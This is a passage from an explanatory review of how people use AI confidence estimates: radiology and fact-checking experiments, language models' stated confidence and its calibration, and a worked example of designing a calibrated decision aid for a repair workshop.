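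That miscalibration weakens the evidence that radiologists underweight the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrated the radiologists' unaided estimates, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own. The model with double counting still fitted best.

### Were the AI's figures too high?

The AI probably overstated how likely disease was, and this miscalibration could also have contributed to the harm in the middle range. In the largest part of the experiment, its probabilities averaged about 31%, while the two main conditions were present in about 15% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues don't state which conditions the 31% covers, but even a general finding of "abnormal" applied to only 19% of patients by the specialists' standard.

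Suppose the AI displayed 35% for cases in which the true frequency was 15%. A radiologist who started at 20% and moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's figure would end at about 24%, further from the true frequency, even without counting any evidence twice. The radiologists' estimates rose when they saw AI figures between 20% and 60%, although using those figures correctly would have lowered their estimates. The quiz may have encouraged them to take the figures at face value.

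The researchers' model can't easily separate this from double counting, because it measures the AI's evidence by the AI's track record, not by the probability displayed. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the predictions, but they did rule out that radiologists simply report whichever probability is higher. Giving some radiologists recalibrated figures would be a more direct test.

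### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues propose using the AI's probability to decide whether a case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. At each level of that probability, they chose the option with the lowest total cost of errors and radiologists' time. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed diagnosis, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' own decisions.

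When the AI's probability was close to zero, the AI alone did better than radiologists who could see that probability. When the probability was in the middle, radiologists did best without seeing it. The cheapest policy therefore rarely had radiologists read cases with the AI's probability. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability.

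This is the threshold rule from the first section, except that a computer applies it, so the operator doesn't have to interpret the figure. The rule needs resolution but not calibration, as long as the designer has measured how well each reader does at each displayed level.

The savings were calculated from the experiment's data, and nobody has tried the policy with these radiologists. The calculation assumes they would read the remaining cases as they read the full mix. In practice, a radiologist who received only the cases that were difficult for the AI would learn something about each case from being asked to read it, and might become more suspicious of every image. The calculation also treats one condition at a time. If the AI can rule out a cloudy lung but a radiologist must still check the same X-ray for a fracture, the hospital saves little of her time.

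The policy also depends on how well the radiologists combine the evidence. The researchers calculated that, for someone who did this perfectly, AI assistance would be the best option for most cases if missed diagnoses were weighted heavily enough. Training that corrected the radiologists' errors would therefore change which cases they should read with the AI.

### Fact-checkers and calibrated probabilities

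In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked when to automate a decision and when to show a person the AI's probability. Their method needs one curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated probability of x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision wherever this probability exceeds V(x).

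The shape of the curve shows whether resolution helps. Suppose an AI gives half of a set of statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. A designer could display 70% for all of them, which would hide the difference but still be calibrated. The accuracies below are invented.

| Displayed probability | Person who sees it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 70% |
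| 90% | 83% | 90% |

People shown 70% every time would be right 68% of the time. If they were shown 50% for some statements and 90% for others, they would be right 74% of the time, so the higher resolution adds 6 percentage points. Automating the statements marked 90% and leaving the rest to people would raise accuracy to 77.5%. Higher resolution improves people's accuracy whenever V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards.

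Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated V in an online experiment in which people saw probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged whether statements were true. The estimated V was convex. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but not enough to cancel the benefit of more precise probabilities.

They then tested five policies on new cases. Their plan, registered as *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), called for 2,000 participants. When people made every decision, showing them the AI's probability led to significantly better results than hiding it. A display with only three levels did about as well as the full probability, which fits the earlier point that a few levels are often enough. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and showed people its probability for the rest,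 but hiding the probability for the rest made no significant difference. The curve had predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points.

Both studies found little benefit from assisting people with the cases where the AI was unsure, and their results favour automating the cases where it was confident. When people had to decide every case, assistance helped the fact-checkers but on average didn't help the radiologists. The fact-checkers saw calibrated figures, which may partly explain the difference, but the tasks and the people also differed in many other ways.

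The two studies also differ on why people underuse the AI. The radiology study attributes it to radiologists giving the AI too little weight. In the other study, fact-checkers gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own evidence. The remedies would differ, since telling people more about the AI's record won't reduce their overconfidence in themselves. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, supports the overconfidence explanation with the radiologists' data, in which those with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

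Better AI may make assistance matter less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the same curve to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be barely more accurate than full automation.

### Experience on the job

Radiologists in the experiment had at most a few sessions with the AI and no feedback on individual cases. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%.

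People can evidently become less reluctant to follow an aid as they use it. It is less clear whether the radiologists were right to follow the AI more often, because agreeing with it more does not show that they were more accurate, and patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them.

Small reader studies sometimes find an average gain from AI assistance, although Agarwal and colleagues did not. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, three less experienced clinicians raised their average AUC from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI assistance. Three participants are too few to outweigh the 227 in Agarwal and colleagues' study, but less experienced clinicians may have more to gain because they have less evidence of their own to double count.

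### Confidence in one's own reading

An aid can also change how well its users know when they are right. This matters because an operator has to compare the aid's chance of being right with her own.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* measured the confidence of dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists as they graded early tooth decay. Without AI, all three groups were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With AI, their confidence rose in both cases. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank for the students and general dentists but remained clearer for the radiologists.

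Other studies found mixed effects on radiologists' confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with AI and changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their classification in 9.7%. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so rereading may explain some of the added confidence. The two readers in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* showed no significant change in confidence.

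A study that measured only accuracy could easily miss the loss among the general dentists. If a dentist is almost as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones, her confidence gives her little help in deciding which images to show a colleague.

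## Language models: confidence conveyed in words and explanations

The radiologists read the AI's probabilities off a screen, but people who use a language model, the software behind chatbots, usually get an answer without a probability. The answer often comes with an explanation, and readers judge from the tone and detail how much to believe it. For each answer, both the model's own probability and the reader's estimate matter, and either set can be badly calibrated or have little resolution.

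*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Steyvers on the "disconnect between what LLMs [large language models] know and what people think they know."

### Two gaps

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "true". The model then wrote an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

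The calibration gap is the difference between the expected calibration error of readers' estimates and that of the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. Both measures score readers and the model separately against the truth, so the calibration gap could be zero even if the model was too cautious and readers were too trusting.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 exam questions from ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. All three are old models now. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each judged 40 answers shown with the model's default explanations. Another 179 saw explanations with altered wording, and the last column is based on these altered explanations. Each cell gives the calibration error in percentage points, then the AUC.

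| Model | Internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4, 0.75 | 26.4, 0.59 | 15.0, 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4, 0.75 | 29.1, 0.60 | 22.5, 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1, 0.78 | 16.5, 0.59 | 11.1, 0.69 |

The discrimination gap was large for every model. With default wording, readers' AUC exceeded 0.5, the level of guessing, by only 33% to 41% as much as the model's did. The calibration gap was large for the two older models but only 2.4 points for GPT-4o mini, whose internal confidence was somewhat too low.

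The researchers' choice of questions may have exaggerated readers' overconfidence. They picked questions to cover the range of internal confidence fairly evenly, which meant including many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected questions, compared with 85% of the 5,000 it answered beforehand, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, because a general belief that the model is good doesn't affect how well a reader ranks its answers.

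### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, the researchers told each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its internal confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, in about nine words.

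Readers' estimates rose with the certainty of the wording and with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference. The "overconfidence" condition in the dot experiment had a similar effect on the AI's figures, raising them without adding resolution.

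Both AUCs were lower than with default explanations, probably because the researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to correctness, so a phrase like "not sure" didn't help readers judge whether an answer was right.

### Matching the words to the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording followed its internal confidence, which nobody in the study had used, by discarding the estimates for which the wording didn't fit. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates made after "not sure" if internal confidence was at most 65%, after "somewhat sure" if it was between 65% and 75%, and after "sure" if it was above 75%.

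On the remaining cases, readers had between 62% and 77% of the model's advantage over guessing. Their calibration also improved, and for GPT-4o mini it was better than the model's own. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same data, so the results are somewhat too favorable. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20.3 points and the AUC was 0.65, both still better than with the default wording. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

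The simulation may also understate the effect of matching. Its participants saw phrases that did not indicate reliability, and people might take more notice of "not sure" if they had learned from experience that it did.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Like the people who predicted incomes with Zhang and colleagues' model, they knew when the advice was doubtful but had no better answer to give. Participants who said they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers in it.

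Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why default explanations convey so little. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has selected an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, which would make the explanation assertive even when another answer was nearly as likely.

### Quizbowl teams and their AI teammates

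In *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied people who could weigh their own knowledge against the AI's. Their 23 participants were experienced players of quizbowl, an American team trivia game. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI systems, which entrants to an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a numerical confidence and a written explanation, and chose a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence. The team had initially answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

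Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time.

Stated confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for their answers. When the two AIs disagreed, teams mostly relied on their own knowledge, and were right 91% of the time. They relied on stated confidence in only 3.6% of these decisions, and were right in 54.5% of those cases. These percentages imply six right out of eleven, which is far too few cases to show that stated confidence was useless. Players may also have used it only when everything else had failed.

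There is nevertheless good reason to distrust a comparison of 93% with 87% here, because different people built the systems and each system produced its figure in its own way. Two aids can each have good resolution and still not be comparable, since 93% from one may indicate a lower chance of being correct than 87% from the other. Gor and colleagues recommend putting all the systems' confidence figures on a common scale.

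Agreement was the cue teams used most, and it sometimes misled them. When a team's first answer was wrong and either AI had the right one, the team kept its own answer only 3.9% of the time. But if one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other was right, the team kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of cases (20 of 31).

Teams did better at judging an AI's overall reliability. On buzzer questions, where an AI could answer without consulting anyone, teams could mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, and those eight gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight.

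### What the 12% refers to

Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. They don't give the two rates behind this figure, so it could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the starting rate were 60%, a relative increase would raise it to about 67%, and an increase of 12 percentage points would raise it to 72%. In their introduction, they write that teams abandoned wrong answers "12% more often", which suggests a relative increase but doesn't confirm it.

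Both readings are hard to reconcile with the other results. Teams that were wrong when an AI had the right answer switched 96.1% of the time. Even if teams had switched every time an explanation cited clues, the explanations that did 12% worse could have made up only about a third of the cases. The 12% figure may describe a narrower group, such as the 178 cases in which a team was confident in its wrong answer, where teams switched 83% of the time.

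The effect may not be causal either, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. They did not vary the explanations, and an AI that can point to the relevant clue is more likely to be right. A team might therefore have switched because it recognised the answer as correct.

They also tested 57 features of the explanations, one at a time, to see which predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. How well an explanation cited evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists. It predicted correctness 74% of the time, where always guessing "right" would have succeeded about 59% of the time. Signs of understanding the question did slightly better, at 76%, but had little to do with what teams chose. The presence of quotation marks predicted teams' choices 70% of the time and was only weakly related to correctness. (GPT-4o rated the evidence and the understanding.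 It may have known some of the answers, which would make its ratings look more predictive than a reader's could be.)

### How good current models' stated confidence is

Matching a model's words to its confidence is useful only if that confidence is informative. Most of the 2026 measurements use the confidence the model states as a number, because developers often don't give outsiders access to its internal probabilities.

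*Confidence Comes from Experience* (September 2026) gives three sets of results for the same models. Each cell again shows the calibration error in points, then the AUC.

| Model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5, 0.85 | 5.9, 0.70 | 7.5, 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6, 0.81 | 22.2, 0.66 | 15.9, 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8.7, 0.81 | 25.6, 0.67 | 31.6, 0.71 |

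In the third set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best calibrated model but the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper also warns that some correction methods bring calibration error close to zero by making the scores nearly the same. The imaginary aid A was perfectly calibrated for the same reason.

*When Words Fall Short* (2026), also from September, found that smaller models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which of their mathematics answers were right. The AUC was 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their Brier scores were almost the same as their calibration errors (0.309 and 0.300 for Claude Haiku 4.5). These models probably stated close to 100% nearly every time, because a model that always stated 100% would have a Brier score and calibration error both equal to its share of wrong answers.

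*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could be expected to know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, GPT-5 at its standard setting 0.117, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

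The researchers conclude that the best models match or exceed the human baseline in calibration. Murphy's formula suggests otherwise for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right 82.7% of the time. Stating that figure for every question would have scored 0.143, so its actual statements improved on a constant by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, for which a constant would have scored 0.208, and improved on that by 0.103. The model matched the volunteer's score by getting more questions right. Its confidence was less informative. (One volunteer is a weak baseline, and much of the volunteer's advantage could have come simply from recognising which questions were unknowable.)

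The same models look far worse on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, lists Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46, and GPT-5 Pro got 32% right with an error of 49. Errors that large must come mostly from overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may be only apparent, since an independent review suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

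A model's confidence can be reliable when it is high even if it is unreliable at middling levels. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026), GPT-5.2's calibration error on proof tasks averaged 12 points but was less than 1 point at its highest confidence level. An operator could accept the answers given at that level and check the rest. The same rule would have been less safe with Gemini 3.1, whose error at its highest confidence level was 12 points.

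*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a September audit, covers the most recent flagship models for which figures are available. On a quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and stated an average confidence of 97.9%. Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated 89.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time but stated 97.8%. These averages don't show whether the models were less confident on the questions they got wrong. Sánchez reports that in a separate test of 41 questions about financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. He is the only author, works for a company, and says that several of his conclusions depend on how he graded the answers.

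Even when a model's confidence has an AUC of 0.8, the user still has a lot of work to do. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found values of 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature on factual questions, largely for older models such as GPT-4. In its example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers must also withhold more than half of its right answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions that Li and Steyvers used for their dot experiments, a model would need an AUC of about 0.84 to achieve the same reduction and keep half of its right answers.

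### What carries over from numerical displays

Some findings about numerical confidence apply to words with little change. Readers put "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order, so three phrases can work like three levels of alarm. Like numbers, words can't add resolution that the model lacks, or help a reader who can neither check a doubtful answer nor improve on it.

Recalibration is harder when a language model expresses confidence in words. A designer can replace a displayed 99% with 95% without changing anything else on the screen, but telling a model to sound less sure can change its argument. One of Steyvers and colleagues' questions asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. When told to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by recommending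 another option. A reader who doubted the right answer was responding to a false claim about physics as well as to the phrase "not sure".

Phrases also mean different things to different people, so no single choice of phrase will be calibrated for everyone. When Steyvers and colleagues compared participants' average ratings of the nine kinds of explanation, the typical correlation between two people was about 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.34 for trivia.

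The largest difference is that an explanation can change two things at once: how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right, and how much weight she gives that estimate against her own opinion. Suppose there are two possible answers and she is 70% sure of hers. The model picks the other one, and she thinks it has a 75% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, her log-odds for her own answer should become

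log(0.70/0.30) − w × log(0.75/0.25) = 0.85 − 1.10w

where w is the weight she gives the model, and 1 is the correct value. At a weight of 0.5 the result is 0.30, so she keeps her answer. A persuasive explanation could make her switch by raising the weight to 1, which gives −0.25. It could also leave the weight at 0.5 and raise her estimate from 75% to 85%, which gives −0.02.

She switches either way, but the remedies differ. Showing her a calibrated 75% would correct an inflated estimate but not a weight that was too high or too low. Steyvers and colleagues measured people's estimates, and Gor and colleagues measured switching, so neither study can separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by showing different explanations beside the same accurate probability and recording both the reader's estimate and her final answer. If readers who gave the same estimate still switched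 more often after certain explanations, those explanations must have changed the weight.

The reader's confidence in her own answer may also move towards the AI's, as it did in *As Confidence Aligns*. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports that this effect persisted after the AI was no longer present, and that feedback reduced but did not eliminate it. An operator affected this way might choose the same answers as before but check fewer of them.

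## Designing a decision aid around the two properties

A designer who wants operators to rely on an aid appropriately can change the estimates it gives, how it displays them, or how people work with it. The order of these changes matters, because recalibrating a probability is wasted work if the probability refers to the wrong event, and showing more levels doesn't help an operator who would respond to every level in the same way.

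Suppose a repair workshop has software that examines a photograph of a broken part and recommends a replacement from a large catalogue. The technician can order the recommended part immediately or first measure the broken one, which always identifies the correct replacement. A wrong order costs $100 and measuring costs $12.

### Defining the event and the options

A figure of 95% could be the chance that the photograph shows the part named, or the chance that the part named will fit. These differ if some catalogue numbers are interchangeable. The technician needs to know whether the part will fit, so the designer should make the figure an estimate of that and record whether each part fits. The designer also has to decide who or what determines whether an answer was right. In the chest X-ray study, how well the AI compared with radiologists depended on whose opinions counted as the truth,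 and that choice can also change measured calibration.

A wrong part costs $100 and measuring costs $12, so the technician should measure when the probability of a fit is below 88%. On an urgent job, where measuring would delay a customer and cost $50, the threshold falls to 50%. The displayed probabilities therefore need to be accurate around 50% and 88%, but it hardly matters if the aid shows 99% when the correct figure is 97%.

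### Testing calibration where people will use the aid

The developer may have tested the software on clean parts in a well-lit studio, but the workshop's photographs show oily parts under a dim lamp. The test needs photographs from the workshop, and enough of them. If an aid is right with probability p, the observed frequency over n cases typically misses p by

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 100 cases with a true reliability of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so 95% of such samples will fall within about 6 points of the truth. The workshop could observe anything from 84% to 96%. The technician's threshold of 88% is inside that range, so 100 cases may not show whether she should measure these parts.

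| Cases marked 90% | Range containing 95% of samples | Average apparent calibration error of a perfectly calibrated aid |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | 2.4 points |
| 400 | ±3 points | 1.2 points |
| 900 | ±2 points | 0.8 points |

The last column shows a problem with expected calibration error. The measure averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated aid will look slightly miscalibrated in any finite test.

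A good overall result can also hide errors in particular kinds of cases. Suppose three quarters of the photographs marked 90% were taken in daylight and the rest in poor light, and the aid is right on 95% of the daylight photographs but only 75% of the others. The 90% figure is perfectly calibrated overall, and because it is above the technician's threshold, she orders every part. She loses an average of $25 on each part photographed in poor light, when she could have measured it for $12.

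Checking calibration within a subgroup takes more data than checking it overall. A sample of 100 would include only about 25 photographs taken in poor light, and their observed frequency could be off by 17 points. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a designer tests 20 subgroups of a perfectly calibrated aid, about one will fall outside its 95% range by chance. It is better to choose a few subgroups beforehand, for a reason such as a known weakness of the camera.

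### Recalibrating

If the figures turn out to be wrong, the designer can use the record of past cases to correct them. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. In its simplest form it divides the log-odds of each stated probability, L, by T:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T))

The designer chooses the T that best fits the outcomes. A T of 1.5 turns 95% into 88% and 75% into 68%. No T changes 50% or moves another figure across it, so none would repair the overstated aid B from the first section, whose 75% should have been 35%. Platt scaling could, because it also adds a constant. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.02 and subtracting 1.74 turns 99% into 95% and 75% into 35%. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same kind of formula to exaggerate their advice, but they fitted it to people's responses instead of the advice's record.

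Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. Suppose an aid marked 100 cases at each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and was right on 58, 74, 70 and 88 of them. It was right less often at 80% than at 70%, so isotonic regression pools those two groups and gives both 72%.

The two methods treat the order of cases differently. Dividing log-odds by T keeps the order exactly. Isotonic regression never reverses it, but it can create ties, and it loses some resolution if the tied groups really differ. (With many possible answers, designers usually apply temperature scaling to the aid's scores for all of them, which can change the order of cases. Suppose one photograph has two plausible matches, at 73% and 27%, and another has a favourite at 77% and three rivals at about 8% each. With a T of 2, the leading figures become 62% and 51%.)

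Neither method adds evidence about a case. If the software gave 90% to both a sharp photograph and a blurred one, a correction that uses only that figure must give both the same new figure. A correction that uses all the scores is still limited to what the software had already extracted from the photograph.

Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling, so it is riskier with little data. If the ten cases with the highest figures all turned out right, it will assign them 100%, even though an aid that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right about 35% of the time. A technician who believed the 100% would never measure those parts. With only a few hundred cases, a correction with one or two adjustable numbers is usually safer. The designer should run the final test of any method on cases not used to fit it.

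### Raising resolution

Suppose the workshop's software is right 80% of the time and displays 80% for every part. The technician should measure every time, at $12 a part. Now suppose a quarter of the photographs are blurred, and the software is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurred ones. A second program could measure the blur and predict when the first is likely to be wrong. The display would then show 90% for sharp photographs and 50% for blurred ones, which raises resolution from zero to 0.03 without changing the software's recommendations. The technician would order without measuring when the photograph is sharp and measure when it is blurred, at an average cost of $10.50 a part.

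An error-predicting program is trained on the aid's past recommendations, each marked right or wrong. It is most useful when it has information that the aid does not use, such as image quality or how unusual a part is. Training is difficult when the aid is good, because there are few errors to learn from. An aid that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases.

Better inputs may be worth more than better resolution. If a brighter lamp removed the blur and the software were then right on 90% of all photographs, the technician could order every part at an average cost of $10. She would be better off, even though resolution would fall back to zero. Resolution helps an operator work around errors, so a designer should first remove any errors that can be removed cheaply.

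Software sometimes calculates a detailed score but shows only "match" or "no match". Showing more of the score raises resolution with almost no extra work, as dividing one alarm into red and amber did.

### Merging levels without losing what matters

Designers often merge levels to make a display easier to read. Suppose the software estimates its reliability at 98% for 40% of parts, 85% for 30%, 60% for 20% and 33% for the remaining 10%. All four estimates are calibrated, and overall reliability is 80%.

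| Display | Resolution | Average cost per part |
|---|---|---|
| All four figures | 0.044 | $8.00 |
| "High" (98% and 85%) and "low" (60% and 33%) | 0.036 | $8.90 |
| "Order" (98%) and "measure" (the rest) | 0.022 | $8.00 |

The parts labelled "high" fit 92% of the time on average, so the technician orders all of them, including those at 85% that she should have measured. The last display has much less resolution but costs her nothing extra, because its boundary separates the parts she should order from those she should measure. A designer who chose between the two simpler displays by resolution alone would pick the worse one.

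However, the "order" and "measure" labels suit only ordinary jobs. On an urgent job, the technician should order at 60% and measure at 33%, but the labels put both figures in the same group. That group averages 68%, so she would order every part in it and lose $1.70 more per urgent job than with the four figures. Merging figures is safe when every case has the same thresholds and the designer knows what they are.

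### Estimating the operator's chance of being right

The technician may also have an opinion about which part to order. To judge whose answer is better, she needs to know her own chance of being right as well as the software's. Ma, Lei and colleagues tried estimating both for each case in *Who Should I Trust* (2023).

Their participants did the same kind of income prediction as Zhang and colleagues', using five facts about each person. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The researchers fitted a set of simple rules to those answers, and the participant edited the rules to match how she thought she had decided. For each new person, the system found the ten most similar people in its records, used the rules to predict what the participant would have answered for them, and counted how often she would have been right. It gave less weight to less similar people, which moved its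 estimate of her accuracy towards 50%.

In a trial with 30 participants, when only the participant or only the AI was right, comparing the two estimates correctly identified which one it was 76% of the time. A rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above 70% did so 67% of the time.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. The researchers chose the 20 test cases so that the AI was right on 14 of them, six of the ten where its confidence was low (60% on average) and eight of the ten where it was high (80% on average). They varied how the system used its estimate of the participant's ability, but not the AI's calibration or resolution.

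| Group | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| The same, plus the participant's estimated chance of being right | 75.8% |
| Participant answers first when her estimated chance is higher | 76.7% |
| No recommendation, only an explanation, when her estimated chance is higher | 75.4% |

Showing only the AI's confidence didn't help. All three groups whose aid used the participant's estimate did better than the confidence-only group, but the difference was significant only for the group that sometimes answered first (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for the other two). The improvement came mostly from participants resisting wrong recommendations.

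Accuracy could have improved further. The group without AI was right on about 80% of the cases the AI got right, which implies that it was right on roughly 54% of the cases the AI got wrong. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would then have been right about 86% of the time.

The individual estimates may not have been essential either. Suppose a participant had a 72% chance of being right on every case. If she had followed the AI at 80% and decided for herself at 60%, she would have been right 76% of the time, about as often as the best group. A designer could therefore begin with an estimate that is much easier to obtain, such as the average accuracy of operators on each kind of case. Ma and colleagues needed 20 unaided answers and an editing session from every participant, and about a quarter of those who saw their estimated chance of being right ignored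 it.

### Calibrating the operator instead

Another approach is to help operators judge their own ability. In a small preliminary test, the 2023 team found that participants' confidence was statistically unrelated to their accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) followed up with three experiments on the same income task.

In the first study, which had 94 participants, people whose own confidence was less well calibrated relied on the AI less appropriately. They followed its wrong advice more often, and they also ended up with wrong answers more often when its advice was right.

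In the second, 241 people worked without AI, and the researchers compared three ways of improving their confidence ratings with no intervention:

- **Considering the opposite.** Participants explained why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. This reduced calibration error, but they found it demanding.
- **Betting.** Participants could stake coins on each answer. This didn't significantly reduce calibration error.
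- **Feedback.** Participants practised on 20 cases, saw the right answers, and then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. This reduced calibration error without making the task feel harder.

People who had no intervention had the worst calibration, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than did people in the two groups that improved.

The third experiment added an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases and displayed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session beforehand. The feedback changed the calibration of the participants' own confidence, while the AI's confidence figures stayed the same. When participants with feedback disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. They rejected less of the AI's correct advice but didn't accept significantly less of its incorrect advice.

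The group that had the feedback session gave more accurate final answers than the other group, but better reliance may not be the main reason. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were also more accurate. These were 78% correct, already above the AI's 75%, and seeing its advice produced no significant further gain. The feedback session gave them 20 extra practice cases with the right answers, so it may mostly have taught them the task. Ma and colleagues also found a significant improvement only in calibration error, which can fall if someone lowers all her confidence ratings without getting better at telling her good answers from her bad ones. Confident wrong answers and unsure right ones both became less common, but not significantly.

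The feedback also did some harm. Participants who received it made more errors on cases where the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. The researchers recommend checking an AI's calibration before calibrating its users, but this harm occurred even though they had selected cases on which the AI was calibrated. The AI was right on nine of the ten cases where its confidence was about 90% and six of the ten where it was about 60%, so seven of the 20 cases were of the harmful kind. The researchers acknowledge that calibration can't eliminate such cases. More resolution could reduce them, but only to five, the number of errors the AI made. With two possible answers, an AI that recommends the likelier one is right at least half the time even when unsure, so there are always at least as many of these cases as errors. Reducing them further would take a more accurate AI.

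### Showing, grouping, withholding or automating

With both sets of accuracies, a designer can choose what to do at each level of the aid's stated probability. The best choice may differ between levels.

| Design | Condition that favours it |
|---|---|
| Show the probability | The operator has evidence of her own, or costs vary from case to case |
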